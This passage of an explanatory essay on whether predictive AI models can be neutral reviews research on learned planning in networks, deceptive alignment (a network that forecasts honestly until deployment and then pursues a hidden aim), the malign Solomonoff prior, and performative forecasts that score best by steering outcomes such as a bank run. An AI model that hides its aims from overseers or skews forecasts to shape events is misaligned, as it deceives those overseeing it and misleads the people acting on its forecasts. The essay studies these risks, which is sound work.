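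An earlier paper from the same group, *Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent* (2022), used networks trained explicitly to learn from examples, so it was less surprising that they did. The later networks learned the method through prediction alone. However, the objective they optimise is a good fit to the sequence so far. If the rule changed halfway through a sequence, optimising this objective would produce poor forecasts for a while, but it wouldn't make the network favour any particular outcome. The sequences are also much simpler than text, so large language models may well learn from context in other ways.

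### Looking ahead in chess

Leela Chess Zero is a strong chess engine that normally combines a neural network with a separate search program. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network alone. The network takes in one position and outputs a probability for each legal move. They selected 22,500 puzzles that the network solves and a weaker version doesn't. In one of them, White sacrifices a knight on the square g6, a black pawn takes it, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4.

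If the network looks ahead, information about h4 should affect its choice of the knight move. To test this, the researchers ran the network on a slightly altered position and copied its internal values for one square into a run on the original position. Copying the values for the square where the third move lands lowered the log odds of the correct first move by an average of 1.88 in one layer, enough to reduce a probability from 50% to 13%. The most influential of 61 squares with no obvious role in each puzzle's solution had an average effect of only 0.55. A simple probe could also identify the third move with 92% accuracy.

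Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found that the same network can process positions up to seven moves ahead and considers more than one line of play. But according to *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025), learned preferences can override look-ahead in a chess network.

Leela's network was built for strong play, so it isn't a pure predictor. These results show that training can produce search inside a network, but they don't show how often training for prediction does so.

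### Planning a rhyme

Rhyming verse is a convenient test for language models because the end of a line constrains the words before it. In 2025, Anthropic researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku followed the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Internal values that stood for "rabbit" were active before the model wrote any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed those values, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit", so the planned word had also shaped the middle of the line. They found planned words in about half of the poems they examined. However, Haiku had received further training as an assistant, and outsiders can't repeat the experiment because its parameters aren't public.

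Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, used a simpler method on 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. These included pretrained versions with no further training, which makes this the best evidence on models trained only to predict. For each of ten rhyme sounds, they averaged a model's internal values at the end of first lines that ended in that sound. To steer the model from one sound to another, they added the difference between the two sounds' averages at the end of a new first line. In most models, the second line then ended with the new sound about as often as the model rhymed without steering. Without steering, one model followed a line ending in "wing" with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". Steered towards "-ight", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

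To check whether the earlier words in the second line led towards the rhyme, they removed the first line and the final word of the second, then asked each model to supply a new final word. Every model chose the intended rhyme more often than chance. Planning was generally stronger in larger models and in those further trained to follow instructions.

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, found less planning in verse. They first tested Qwen-3 models on sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the model has to write "an" because "accountant" comes next. The 14-billion-parameter model chose "an" in more than 80% of the cases that needed it, while the two smallest always chose "a". Suppressing the internal values for the planned noun made "an" less likely, so the model was using the noun to choose the article.

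In couplets, steering the larger Qwen models produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time, but the words leading up to it fit the new rhyme no better than those written without steering. Hanna and Ameisen conclude that these models often choose a rhyme early but seldom build the line around it. Differences between the tests may explain part of their disagreement with Maar and colleagues. Hanna and Ameisen kept steering the model while it produced the final word, which could hide a small contribution from the earlier words. Their main experiments used models trained further after pretraining. They compared these with purely pretrained versions only on behaviour, and the pretrained versions were slightly better at choosing between "a" and "an".

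The location of the plan also differs between models. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) found that in the largest Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 models they tested, a probe could read information about the coming rhyme at the line break, the last point before the second line begins. They then replaced the internal values there with values from a couplet with a different rhyme. This changed the rhyme up to 63% of the time in Gemma-3-27B, but hardly ever in any other model, including one with 70 billion parameters. The other models continued to rely on the last word of the first line and apparently didn't use the rhyme information at the line break.

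When a model predicts a poem that someone has already written, its expectation of "rabbit" helps it predict the words leading up to the ending but doesn't affect the ending itself. The expectation helps cause the ending only when the model is writing the poem. Even then, the experiments provide no evidence that a model chose "rabbit" for its effect on readers.

### Whether prediction could lead to an aim about the world

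Prediction training seems to give a model only a modest incentive to plan even a line of text. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that planning is hard to learn and that pretraining makes it less necessary. If a model wrongly predicts "a" before "accountant", it still receives the correct "an" before predicting the next word, so it never has to continue from its own mistake. They expect more pressure to plan when developers use rewards to train a model on text it generates itself.

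Training gives even less support to an aim about the world. The training text already exists, so a prediction can't change the right answer, and the loss doesn't reward the network for affecting anything else. Gradient descent also gives some protection against a network that interferes with its own training. For example, certain patterns of memory access can flip nearby bits in a computer, and a network might happen to produce such a pattern and lower its recorded loss. A method that tried random changes and kept those that scored best would preserve this behaviour. Gradient descent instead calculates gradients from the formula the network is supposed to compute, which doesn't include memory faults, so it doesn't push the parameters towards causing more of them.

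Pursuing a goal also requires extra mechanisms. A factory robot has to plan in the world to do its job, so training might give it a good planner with the wrong goal. A predictor that never plans to change the world can reach the same loss as one that does, and it should be simpler. If a predictor's inner search had a slightly wrong objective, the usual result would be inaccurate forecasts, which further training could correct.

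But a network with an aim might have good reason to predict accurately. For example, a network whose lasting aim is to keep meadows dry might learn that it is in training and that developers deploy the most accurate predictors. It could then serve its aim best by giving honest forecasts until deployment. Its training loss would be as low as that of a predictor with no aim, and so would the loss of a network waiting until deployment to flood meadows. Hubinger and colleagues call this deceptive alignment and consider it one of the most dangerous ways for an inner objective to go wrong. A language model could plausibly learn what this requires, since people write a great deal about how they train and deploy AI.

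The disagreement is mostly about whether training would produce such a network. Gradient descent works in small steps, and a network that gave slight weight to its effects on the world would predict no better than one that ignored them, so the loss does not reinforce this tendency. Those who worry about deception reply that when many networks predict equally well, inductive bias also affects which one training produces. A network that predicts people needs to represent plans and goals anyway, and one general planner might be simpler than machinery that can only predict other people's plans.

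This reply shows that a low loss can't rule out a hidden aim, but it doesn't show that one is likely. Even a network with a general planner would need something more to give that planner a goal about the world and maintain the goal across every kind of text. That seems to make the network more complex than a plain predictor, although nobody knows how to measure simplicity in the sense that affects which network gradient descent finds.

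Held-out loss would be a poor way to settle the question for a particular model. If a predictor gave a flood a probability of 0.01 instead of the true 0.9 on one question in a million, and was otherwise perfect, its average loss would rise by only about 0.000004. A wrapper that used that one prediction to choose an action could still choose one that floods a town.

No one seems to have shown that a model trained only to predict has a lasting aim about the world. The studies of sequences, chess and rhymes didn't test for one. The coin-flip test by Marks and colleagues comes closer to doing so, and the pretrained model was typically neutral on it. This is mildly reassuring about pretraining, but a predictor that acted on such an aim only after deployment would pass the test too.

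A hidden aim of this kind would be a practical failure of neutrality, except where more than one answer would be accurate. But more data of the same kind might not remove the aim from a real network, because the network would already predict that data well.

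## Whether an ideal Bayesian predictor would be neutral

Solomonoff induction, the prediction method inside AIXI, has unlimited computing power and makes perfect use of its data, so it is a good test of whether neutrality can fail in principle. In 2016 the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that it can, because agents with their own aims could control some of the predictor's forecasts even after it had predicted a long run of observations correctly.

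### Every program as a hypothesis

Solomonoff induction represents observations as a string of 0s and 1s. Its hypotheses are the computer programs whose output begins with that string, and a program *n* bits long has a weight of 2⁻ⁿ. To predict the next bit, the method adds up the weights of all the programs that fit so far and works out what share of the total belongs to programs that print a 1 next:

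    M(x) = Σ 2^(−length of p),   summed over programs p whose output begins with x
    P(next bit is 1 | x) = M(x followed by 1) / M(x)

Suppose only three programs fit the data. One is 10 bits long and prints a 0 next, and the others are 12 and 13 bits long and print a 1. Their weights are in the ratio 8:2:1, so the probability of a 0 is 8/11, or about 73%. Researchers call the starting weights the Solomonoff prior or the universal prior.

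In *Solomonoff Induction*, Sterkenburg (2026) proves a limit on how badly a weighted average of this kind can do. If a 1,000-bit program prints the data exactly, the predictor's total log loss is at most 1,000 bits, however long the sequence. Giving the true outcome a probability of 1 in 1,000 adds about 10 bits to the loss, so the predictor can make at most about 100 such errors. But the proof doesn't limit when they happen or how much depends on them.

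No computer could run this method exactly. The philosopher Hilary Putnam showed in 1963 that any computable predictor fails on some computable sequence. We can build such a sequence by calculating the predictor's forecast at each step and making the next bit the one that the forecast gave the lower probability.

### Inhabitants who control a forecast

*The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (Xu, 2020) explains Christiano's argument. Some very short programs simulate whole universes. Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to fixed rules, takes between 6 and 96 bytes, depending on the programming language. Solomonoff induction ignores running time, so such a program could run long enough for intelligent beings to evolve. The program also has to specify which part of its universe to print, perhaps the state of one cell at regular intervals.

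The inhabitants might discover that their universe has simple laws and so has a large weight in the prior. They could then work out where people in other universes use Solomonoff induction to make important decisions, calculate what those people observe, and reproduce it in the cells that a program is likely to print. Their program would then fit the data as well as an accurate simulation of our world does. When an important decision came up, they would switch to whatever forecast led to the choice they preferred.

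This works without anything travelling between universes. In Xu's example, we are the inhabitants. Some program simulates our universe and, every hour from the year 2100, prints a 1 if there is a cubic metre of iron on the Moon and a 0 if there isn't. We could choose what it prints by moving iron to or from the Moon.

The inhabitants choose when the program deviates, so it doesn't need an extra instruction that would make it longer than one that never deviates. The program contains only the laws and starting state of their universe and a rule for what to print.

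Now suppose people use Solomonoff induction to predict the readings of a river gauge. The lengths here are invented:

| Part of the program | Direct simulation of our world | Route through the inhabitants |
|---|---|---|
| Laws and starting state of the universe | 600 bits | 600 bits |
| Where to find the output | 400 bits | 100 bits |
| Which of the copied data streams is ours | none | 250 bits |
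| Total | 1,000 bits | 950 bits |

The second route is 50 bits shorter, so it gets 2⁵⁰ (about a quadrillion) times the weight. As long as both programs fit the data, more readings don't change this ratio, and the predictor assigns almost all its probability to whatever the inhabitants choose to forecast.

### How long the influence lasts

Every false forecast that someone checks reduces the inhabitants' influence. If many such programs together have a 50-bit lead and put 99.9% of their weight on a false forecast, the true outcome removes that 99.9% and shrinks the lead by about 10 bits. They can make about five such forecasts before the direct simulation catches up. In a review of Xu's essay, John Wentworth concludes that with enough data the inhabitants lose all their influence in any computable world. He adds that this guarantee doesn't cover a world whose events depend on the predictor's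 own output, because the predictor is uncomputable.

Christiano replies that the danger arises when people make important decisions using a forecast that nobody can check, or that they can check only after a catastrophe. In *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them*, for instance, people use the predictor to find out in advance what someone will say after thinking alone in a sealed room for a year. They might act on a false answer long before the year ends.

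A wrapper also leaves many forecasts unchecked, because it gets data only on the action it takes. Suppose the true chance of a flood is 0.9 if the keeper opens the sluice gate and 0.2 if it stays shut, but the inhabitants' program gives 0.1 for opening it. The bird reserve keeps the gate shut, so the program never loses weight for its false forecast. The hay farmer would open the gate on the same forecast, and a flood would probably follow, which would lower the program's weight. A commenter on Cole Wyeth's *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025) points out that false predictions about actions nobody is likely to choose can go undetected. So "unlimited data" would also have to include trials of the rejected actions.

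### The cost of finding our data

The 50-bit lead is only an assumption, and most of the dispute is about whether there would be any lead. Inhabitants who want to copy our river gauge also have to single it out from everything else in every universe they could simulate. It's not obvious why this should take fewer bits than pointing to the gauge directly.

Wyeth rejected Christiano's argument for this reason, then partly changed his mind. Solomonoff induction doesn't assume that its data come from a computer or a living observer, so a direct program has to pick out the gauge from all possible sources of data, including the insides of stars. The inhabitants care only about data that affect decisions, so they have fewer sources to choose from. Xu guesses that between one in a million and one in a billion universes use a version of the prior that strongly favours the inhabitants, and that about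 one decision in a thousand is important. By concentrating on those cases, the inhabitants would need 30 to 40 fewer bits.

Running more simulations may not help the simulators. In a comment that Wyeth quotes, Wei Dai imagines a civilisation that runs a trillion copies of our world, each with about as much weight as the original. Wyeth denies that the copies together get a trillion times the weight of one. If a program has to specify which copy to read, it needs about 40 extra bits, which cancels the gain from having a trillion copies.

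The inhabitants also can't see which part of their universe a program outputs, so they have to guess, and most guesses will be wrong. Xu replies that they could send the same message through many likely places at once, and that a direct simulation also has to pick out an obscure place in its universe.

Xu estimates that a Game of Life universe with intelligent inhabitants, including the rule for reading one cell, might take only 16 bytes. This is speculative, since it assumes that intelligent life can arise from a starting pattern that fits in an 8-by-8 square. It also leaves out the bits needed to account for the inhabitants choosing to copy our data. The estimate makes it plausible that short programs contain intelligent life, but doesn't establish that producing our data through those inhabitants takes a shorter program than producing it directly.

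Vanessa Kosoy, in another review of Xu's essay, traces the problem to hypotheses that describe the predictor's observations instead of the world. Such a hypothesis needs rules connecting the laws of physics to a particular sensor, and these rules may have a shorter description by the inhabitants' route. Kosoy proposes a form of reasoning that doesn't need the rules. Christiano agrees this would remove one of the inhabitants' advantages but doubts it would solve the problem.

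### The choice of programming language

A program's length depends on the language it is written in. Changing the language changes every length by at most a fixed number of bits, because a program in one language can include an interpreter for the other. That limit can be large, and a change of 50 bits is enough to reverse the result in the table. If a different language made the direct simulation 60 bits shorter and left the other route the same length, the direct simulation would have about 1,000 times the other route's weight.

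To design such a language, we would already need to know a lot about our universe and our place in it. Sterkenburg concludes more broadly that no prior is truly universal, so we can't appeal to a uniquely neutral language. The inhabitants can also focus on people whose language happens to favour them.

Xu discusses making the language depend on detailed historical records, so that inhabitants would have to simulate our history very precisely to predict which language we use. This should make it harder for them to target a particular decision, unless they have enough computing power to run the simulation easily.

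### What the inhabitants could compute

The blogger nostalgebraist (2024) points out in *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* that the inhabitants live in a computable universe, so they can't calculate the forecasts of an uncomputable prior or simulate anyone who uses it. They could simulate people who use an approximation. But people who need answers in a reasonable time would choose an approximation that favours fast programs, and a program that simulates a whole universe before it prints anything would get little weight. So the inhabitants couldn't influence the practical prior they understand, and although they could influence the ideal one, they wouldn't understand it well enough to exploit it.

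Defenders reply that people often influence a process they can't reproduce. An expert who is one of ten advisers to a government can guess which signs of competence the officials will trust without building a copy of the government. The inhabitants might similarly reason about the prior in general terms.

Nostalgebraist answers that the errors in this reasoning could build up. The inhabitants' approximate model of the predictor contains other inhabitants, who need a cruder model of the predictor, and so on. Nobody in the discussion has a mathematical model showing whether a useful message would survive all these levels. This seems to be the most serious gap in the argument, because the inhabitants have to know both which forecast would serve them and how to send it.

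### Penalties for running time

Schmidhuber (2002) objected to the universal prior on other grounds, because it can give high probability to data that are extremely hard to compute. He proposed the speed prior, a measure based on the fastest way of computing the data. In Xu's description, it subtracts the logarithm of a program's running time, so a program loses one bit each time its running time doubles. If the inhabitants' program took 2⁶⁰ times as long as the direct one, its 50-bit lead would become a 10-bit deficit.

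However, a direct simulation of our universe from its beginning would also be extremely slow. A strong penalty on slowness would exclude both and favour shortcuts, such as a formula that predicts the river from recent rainfall. This is closer to how hydrologists work, but the predictor's accuracy would then be guaranteed only relative to other fast programs.

Favoring fast programs doesn't rule out hidden aims either. Xu describes Evan Hubinger's argument about programs that search for a neural network and then use it to make predictions. Finding the fastest network takes time, so the fastest program overall might use a slower one, which could put some of its spare computation toward another purpose.

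Another commenter on Wyeth's essay suggests considering only programs below a fixed length and running time. This makes the method computable, and its total surplus loss is still bounded, but the bound again allows a few errors at important moments.

### Predictors that suspect a simulation

*"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument* (Matolcsi, 2024) leaves out most of the technical detail. In its example, humans consult an honest oracle about whether to fight a war. The oracle reasons that simulations of such moments may greatly outnumber real ones, and that the simulators would probably reward surrender. If it is probably in a simulation, the accurate forecast is that surrender will turn out better, so it reports that. But the people who asked may be in the real world, where the forecast is wrong.

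Matolcsi's remedy is to weigh each possibility by how much is at stake. Suppose the oracle thinks it has a 99.9% chance of being in a simulation, but a million times as much depends on the decision in the real world. The real case then gets a weight of 0.001 × 1,000,000 = 1,000, and the simulated case gets 0.999. A wrapper could apply these weights only if the predictor gave separate forecasts for the two cases.

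The simulators might also want different things, so their efforts could cancel out. Xu replies that the simplest universe whose simulators care about a given decision may have most of the influence over it, or that simulators in several universes could take turns. Different simulators could then control different decisions, and the predictor would be biased without having one consistent final goal.

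If Christiano's argument is sound, even an ideal reasoner with a perfect record of accuracy might not be neutral, because its prior is still an inductive bias. Solomonoff induction would then fail in principle, at least on questions whose answers nobody checks. An ideal predictor whose prior gave enough weight to the true hypothesis wouldn't have this problem, and the design by Bengio and colleagues assumes a suitably neutral prior.

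The argument gives little reason to expect the same failure in current neural networks. *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (2025) proposes a close connection between language models and Solomonoff induction, but an approximation need not share this flaw. Gradient descent adjusts one network of limited size and doesn't weigh every possible program. A network that does a fixed amount of computation per token can't simulate a universe long enough for life to evolve, so this worry is different from the one about inner optimisers that form during training. Wyeth guesses that the universal prior "probably isn't malign in practice", and Christiano and Matolcsi also doubt that the problem matters much in realistic cases. Kosoy is more worried, because a sufficiently capable AI could reason about possible simulators without simulating them.

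## Predictions that change the outcomes they forecast

When people act on a forecast, they can change the outcome it predicts, which can cause problems even for a predictor with a perfect prior. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) call such forecasts performative in *Performative Prediction*. For example, a bank's model may estimate that an applicant is likely to default on a loan. The bank then charges a higher interest rate, which makes a default more likely.

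### Self-fulfilling and self-defeating forecasts

The loan forecast is self-fulfilling, because making it raises the chance that it comes true. Other forecasts are self-defeating. If a traffic service predicts that a road will be clear, drivers switch to it and fill it. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (2020) gives the example of a forecast that a disease will spread, which may alarm a government into drastic action. The forecast then looks wrong, perhaps only because people acted on it.

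In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that accurate public forecasts of the economy were impossible for this reason. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, replied that a forecaster who knows how people will react to a forecast can look for one that will be right after they have reacted (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023, a survey also titled *Performative Prediction*).

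### The response function and its fixed points

Let *p* be the probability of an event that a forecaster reports, and f(p) the event's actual probability once the report is out. The response function f describes how the world reacts to each report. A report is a fixed point if f(p) = p, meaning the report is accurate once it is out.

Suppose the neighbours of the riverside meadow pile up more sandbags when the forecast risk of a flood is higher, so that a forecast of p makes the actual risk f(p) = 0.9 − 0.5p. Without sandbags the risk is 90%, but if the forecaster reports 90%, the risk falls to 45%. If she reports 45%, the neighbours pile up fewer sandbags and the risk is 67.5%. A report of 60% is accurate, because 0.9 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.6.

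Grunberg, Modigliani and Simon showed that there is always a fixed point if f is continuous. On a graph of f(p) against p, a report is accurate where the curve meets the diagonal. The curve starts on or above the diagonal at p = 0 and ends on or below it at p = 1, so it must meet the diagonal somewhere.

When a small change in the forecast can make the probability of the outcome jump, there may be no accurate forecast. Suppose the neighbours put out sandbags to protect a meadow only if the forecast is above 50%, and the flood risk is 20% with sandbags and 80% without them. No single number is then accurate. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that a forecaster can still be calibrated by choosing reports at random. Here she could toss a coin to choose between 50% and 50.01%. The meadow would flood after 80% of the first reports and 20%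 of the second, or half the time overall. These forecasts count as calibrated only because the test treats the two reports as practically the same. A farmer who noticed which number was reported could tell whether the risk was really 80% or 20%.

Retraining can also lead a model to a fixed point. Suppose a bank sets interest rates using its forecast *p* of the chance that a borrower defaults, and the actual chance is then 0.1 + 0.5*p*. If the model forecasts 10%, 15% of borrowers default. After retraining on those loans, it forecasts 15%, and 17.5% default. Further rounds approach 20%, where the forecast is accurate. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges in this way if the loss function has a suitable shape and the data don't change too much in response to the model. Otherwise, it may never converge.

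### A bank run with three accurate forecasts

A response function can have several fixed points. In an example from Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, a newspaper publishes an AI's estimate of the probability of a run on a bank. Depositors read it before deciding whether to withdraw their money, and the actual probability of a run is:

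    f(p) = p − 1.5 × (p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

The last term is zero when *p* is 0.1, 0.6 or 0.9, so a published forecast of 10%, 60% or 90% would be exactly right.

Suppose the AI chooses the report with the best expected score. Both scoring methods below are proper, meaning that honest reporting gets the best expected score if the forecast doesn't affect the outcome. One is the quadratic score, which is 1 minus twice the Brier score, and the other is log loss, which developers use to train language models.

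| Reported probability of a run | Actual probability | Quadratic score (higher is better) | Log loss (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8.1% | 0.838 | infinite |
| 10% | 10% | 0.820 | 0.325 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.520 | 0.673 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.820 | 0.325 |
| 97.3% | 93.7% | 0.880 | 0.252 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.892 | infinite |

Under the quadratic score, the best report is that a run is certain. That report earns 1 if the run happens and −1 if it doesn't, so the expected score is 0.946 − 0.054 = 0.892. Under the log loss, reporting certainty carries an infinite penalty if the bank survives, so the best report is about 97.3%, at which the actual risk is about 93.7%. In both cases the AI overstates the risk and makes a run more likely than any accurate forecast would.

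An AI that reported a low risk could exaggerate too, but it would gain less. The best report below 60% is about 3% under the quadratic score, which gives a score of 0.844, and about 5.5% under the log loss, which gives a loss of 0.301. The gain is smaller because depositors respond less to a change in the report near 10% than near 90%. Raising the report by one point near 90% raises the risk by about 0.64 points, while lowering it by one point near 10% lowers the risk by only about 0.4. If we swapped "run" and "no run" in the formula, the same AI would do best by keeping depositors calm.

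The AI can improve its score by matching the outcome or by making the outcome easier to predict. If the risk stayed at 94.6% whatever the newspaper printed, the best report would be 94.6%, with a score of 0.898. But if the AI reported 94.6%, fewer depositors would panic, the risk would fall to about 92.6%, and the score would be only 0.862. The AI scores higher if it gives up a little accuracy to keep the outcome predictable.

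*Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points*, an earlier essay on the same research, compares this to a trader who can move a market. Suppose she owns 900 contracts that each pay $1 if there is a run. She buys 50 more at 95 cents, and the purchase alarms enough people to raise the probability of a run from 90% to 93%. She loses about $1 on the new contracts, which are worth 93 cents each, but her original 900 gain $27 in value.

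### Why the best report is almost never accurate

The bank's response function may look contrived, but a short calculation shows that the problem is general. The expected Brier score for a report *p* is f(p) × (1 − p)² + (1 − f(p)) × p². Its slope, which shows whether a slightly higher report would do worse or better, is:

    2 × (p − f(p)) − f′(p) × (2p − 1)

Here f′(p) is the slope of the response function. At a fixed point the first term is zero, because the report is accurate. The second term is zero only if *p* is one half or a small change in the report does not affect the outcome. Otherwise the forecaster can improve the score by making the report slightly inaccurate.

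Oesterheld and colleagues prove a version of this for every sufficiently smooth, strictly proper scoring rule. If we draw a smooth response function at random from a broad class, the best report has zero probability of being a fixed point, excluding reports that give some outcome zero probability.

Even when f has only one fixed point, an inaccurate report can score best. Suppose f(p) = 0.6 + 0.25p, so the only accurate report is 80%. Under the quadratic score, the report with the best expected score is 95%, although the actual probability is then about 84%. Under the log loss, the best-scoring report is about 87%, and the actual probability is then about 82%.

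The same calculation limits the error. Setting the slope to zero gives:

    p − f(p) = f′(p) × (p − 1/2)

Since *p* differs from one half by at most one half, the error is at most half the steepest slope of f, or 12.5 percentage points when that slope is 0.25. For the log loss, the limit is about 0.22 times the steepest slope, or about 5.6 percentage points in the same example. A forecaster with little influence over the outcome therefore has little reason to misreport.

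To measure the errors with more outcomes, Oesterheld and colleagues generated 1,000 random linear response functions with five possible outcomes and found the best report under the quadratic score for 948 of them. They measured error as the straight-line distance between the reported and actual probabilities. The average error was 0.10 and the median was about 0.08. An error of 0.10 is roughly equivalent to overstating one outcome by 7 percentage points and understating another by 7. Nobody knows how closely random linear functions resemble the way people respond to real forecasts.

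### Changing the scoring rule

If there are only two outcomes and the slope of f has a known limit, a different scoring rule can bring the best report as close to accurate as we like. Under the rule that Oesterheld and colleagues use, the penalty for misreporting grows exponentially with the reported probability, so at every point it rises fast enough to outweigh most of what the forecaster could gain by influencing the outcome.

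The drawback is that the penalties for misreporting become extremely uneven. Suppose the outcome never moves by more than the report does, and we want errors below one percentage point. An exponential rule of this kind then penalizes a small misreport about 17 million times as much when the true probability is two thirds as when it is one half. A person would hardly care about forecasts near one half, and a network trained this way might learn to predict them badly. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that any rule with such a guarantee has the same defect.

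With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small for every response function with a given limit on its slope. Many different reports would then earn the same score if they were accurate. A forecaster can move from one to another with little loss of score, and this may shift the world towards outcomes that earn a higher score. The theorem doesn't show that the unavoidable error is large. When influence is weak, the proof establishes an error of only about 0.013 times the limit on the slope. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) proves another impossibility result for proper scoring rules and proposes two ways around it.

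### Fines for misreporting

Another idea is to fine a forecaster who misreports. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, models an expert who knows the true probability of an event and a user who may audit the expert's report. An audit is more likely to catch a misreport that is further from the truth.

Chan considers two ways a report might change the probability. In the drift model, the probability moves partway towards the report, as when a forecast of inflation makes people buy goods early and pushes up prices. In the reversion model, a confident report moves the probability towards 50%, as when supporters of a candidate who seems certain to win don't bother to vote.

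Under both models, honest reporting is never best with a strictly proper scoring rule, however large the fine, unless the true probability is 0, one half or 1. A very small lie is always worthwhile because the expected fine grows with the square of the lie, while the gain from influencing the outcome grows in proportion to it. For the drift model with the quadratic score, Chan derives the best report:

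    best report = p + α(2p − 1) / (k + 2 − 4α)

Here *p* is the true probability, α is how far the outcome moves towards the report, and *k* measures the severity of the fine. If *p* is 70% and α is 0.25, the best report is 80% without a fine, 75% when *k* is 1, and 71% when *k* is 9. Larger fines reduce the error but don't remove it.

Chan proposes paying the expert a flat fee and relying on the fine alone. The expert then gains nothing by influencing the outcome, so honesty is the best strategy. However, Chan admits that it's unclear how anyone would fine an algorithm, and the audit has to depend on the true probability, which is what the user wanted to learn.

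Chan also defines an honest report as one that gives the probability as it stood before the report, so an honest report can be inaccurate. In the reversion model, if that probability is 90% and the expert reports 90%, the actual probability falls to about 64%. A report of about 78% would be accurate, but the flat fee gives the expert a reason to report 90%.

### Whether steering is a fault

Many researchers in machine learning don't regard influence over the outcome as a fault. According to *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), the field looks for algorithms for producing models that work well on the data those models bring about. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish two ways a model can do this, by learning to predict the data as they are or by steering people towards more predictable behaviour.

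A model can be accurate about the data it brings about and still score poorly. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) shows that retraining can even settle on the model with the worst score. In an example from Perdomo, an event's actual probability is one percentage point closer to 50% than the forecast, except that a forecast of exactly 50% leads to 51%. A forecaster who tosses a coin to choose between 50% and a number just above it is calibrated in the sense described earlier, but has an expected Brier score of about 0.25, the worst available. A forecast of 0% or 100% would be off by one point and have an expected score of 0.01. Perdomo concludes that a good predictor should steer outcomes as well as forecast them.

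Steering outcomes through predictions makes sense when people agree on what they want, since doctors predict disease in order to prevent it. But the Brier score doesn't reward prevention. If the forecast in Perdomo's example were about whether a patient will fall ill, reports of 0% and 100% would score equally well, even though the patient would almost certainly stay healthy after the first and fall ill after the second. For this reason, Oesterheld and colleagues are more wary of steering and treat any incentive to do something other than predict honestly as a problem.

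### When accuracy doesn't settle the answer

If we could train the newspaper's AI to report only fixed points, it would still have to choose between 10%, 60% and 90%. More data, or even a perfect model of the response function, wouldn't settle the choice, because each of the three forecasts would be accurate if published. Even Armstrong's oracle could give any of them, and the regulator and the investor from the earlier bank-run example would want different ones. The predictor therefore can't be neutral even in principle, because something other than accuracy has to determine which forecast it gives.

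The scoring rule could determine which accurate forecast the AI reports. A proper scoring rule remains proper if we add a bonus that depends only on what happens, since a forecaster with no influence can't affect whether it receives the bonus. But if the forecaster can influence depositors, a 1-point bonus for a run gives it a direct reason to cause one, while a bonus for no run gives it a reason to prevent one. Limited to accurate forecasts, the AI would report a 90% chance of a run with the first bonus and 10% with the second. The exponential rule has a similar effect even without a bonus, because it always gives the accurate report with the highest probability the highest score. It would therefore favour the forecast with a 90% chance of a run if the newspaper asked for the probability of a run, but the one with a 10% chance of a run if it asked for the probability that the bank survives.

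The starting forecast could also determine where later forecasts end up. Suppose the newspaper repeatedly replaces its forecast with the actual probability that the last one led to. If it starts at 50%, the next forecasts are lower and end up close to 10%. If it starts at 70%, they rise towards 90%. The procedure has neither a run nor calm as its goal, but it still determines which one is likely. *Stop gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, by Treutlein and Hudson, examines whether real training works more like this or produces predictors that maximise their scores.

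The problem arises only if the forecast can affect the outcome. Grunberg and Modigliani distinguished public predictions from private ones, which don't influence the outcome. If a wrapper doesn't share its predictor's answers, they can affect the world only through the wrapper's actions. The formula uses the probability of each outcome given an action, so for a single choice that probability doesn't depend on what the predictor reports.

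But the problem can return when a wrapper makes several decisions. Suppose the bird reserve's wrapper queries the predictor about whether the meadow will be wet next month if the wrapper opens the sluice gate today. The meadow will stay wet only if the wrapper also builds a small dam tomorrow, and it will build the dam only if the predictor forecasts a wet meadow. Either forecast, wet or dry, would therefore be accurate. The wrapper could avoid this by querying the predictor about whole plans, such as opening the gate today and building the dam tomorrow, but the number of plans grows very quickly with the number of decisions.

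## When training rewards a predictor for steering the world

A forecaster who tries to maximise a score has a reason to steer outcomes, but a neural network learns only what its training procedure reinforces. Two procedures can use the same scoring rule and still differ in whether they reinforce steering.

### An argument and its withdrawal

In January 2019, a contributor to an AI alignment forum argued that training for accuracy alone could make a predictor behave like an agent. For example, a predictor might watch an AI laboratory through a camera and forecast what the camera will record. If the staff read its forecasts and act on them, an accurate forecast has to be a fixed point, meaning that it is still right after people react to it. If there are several fixed points, some will probably be easier to forecast in detail than others. According to the argument, the predictor would report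 the one that gave it the best score.

Suppose two of the staff, Alice and Bob, suspect each other of plotting, and Bob asks the predictor what Alice will do. If it forecasts that she will denounce him, he spreads rumours about her, and she denounces him. If it forecasts that she will support him on an important question, he decides he was wrong about her and makes peace, and she supports him. Either forecast would come true, and the predictor would supposedly give whichever led to events it could predict more easily. It would then steer any wrapper that relied on it towards predictable futures, whatever the wrapper's goal.

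The contributor later withdrew the argument. Suppose the predictor publishes a forecast of a quarrel 70% of the time and a reconciliation 30% of the time, and whatever it publishes comes true. The camera then records a quarrel 70% of the time. If *q* is the probability the model gives to a quarrel, its average log loss on these recordings, and the slope of that loss, are:

    loss  = −0.7 × ln(q) − 0.3 × ln(1 − q)
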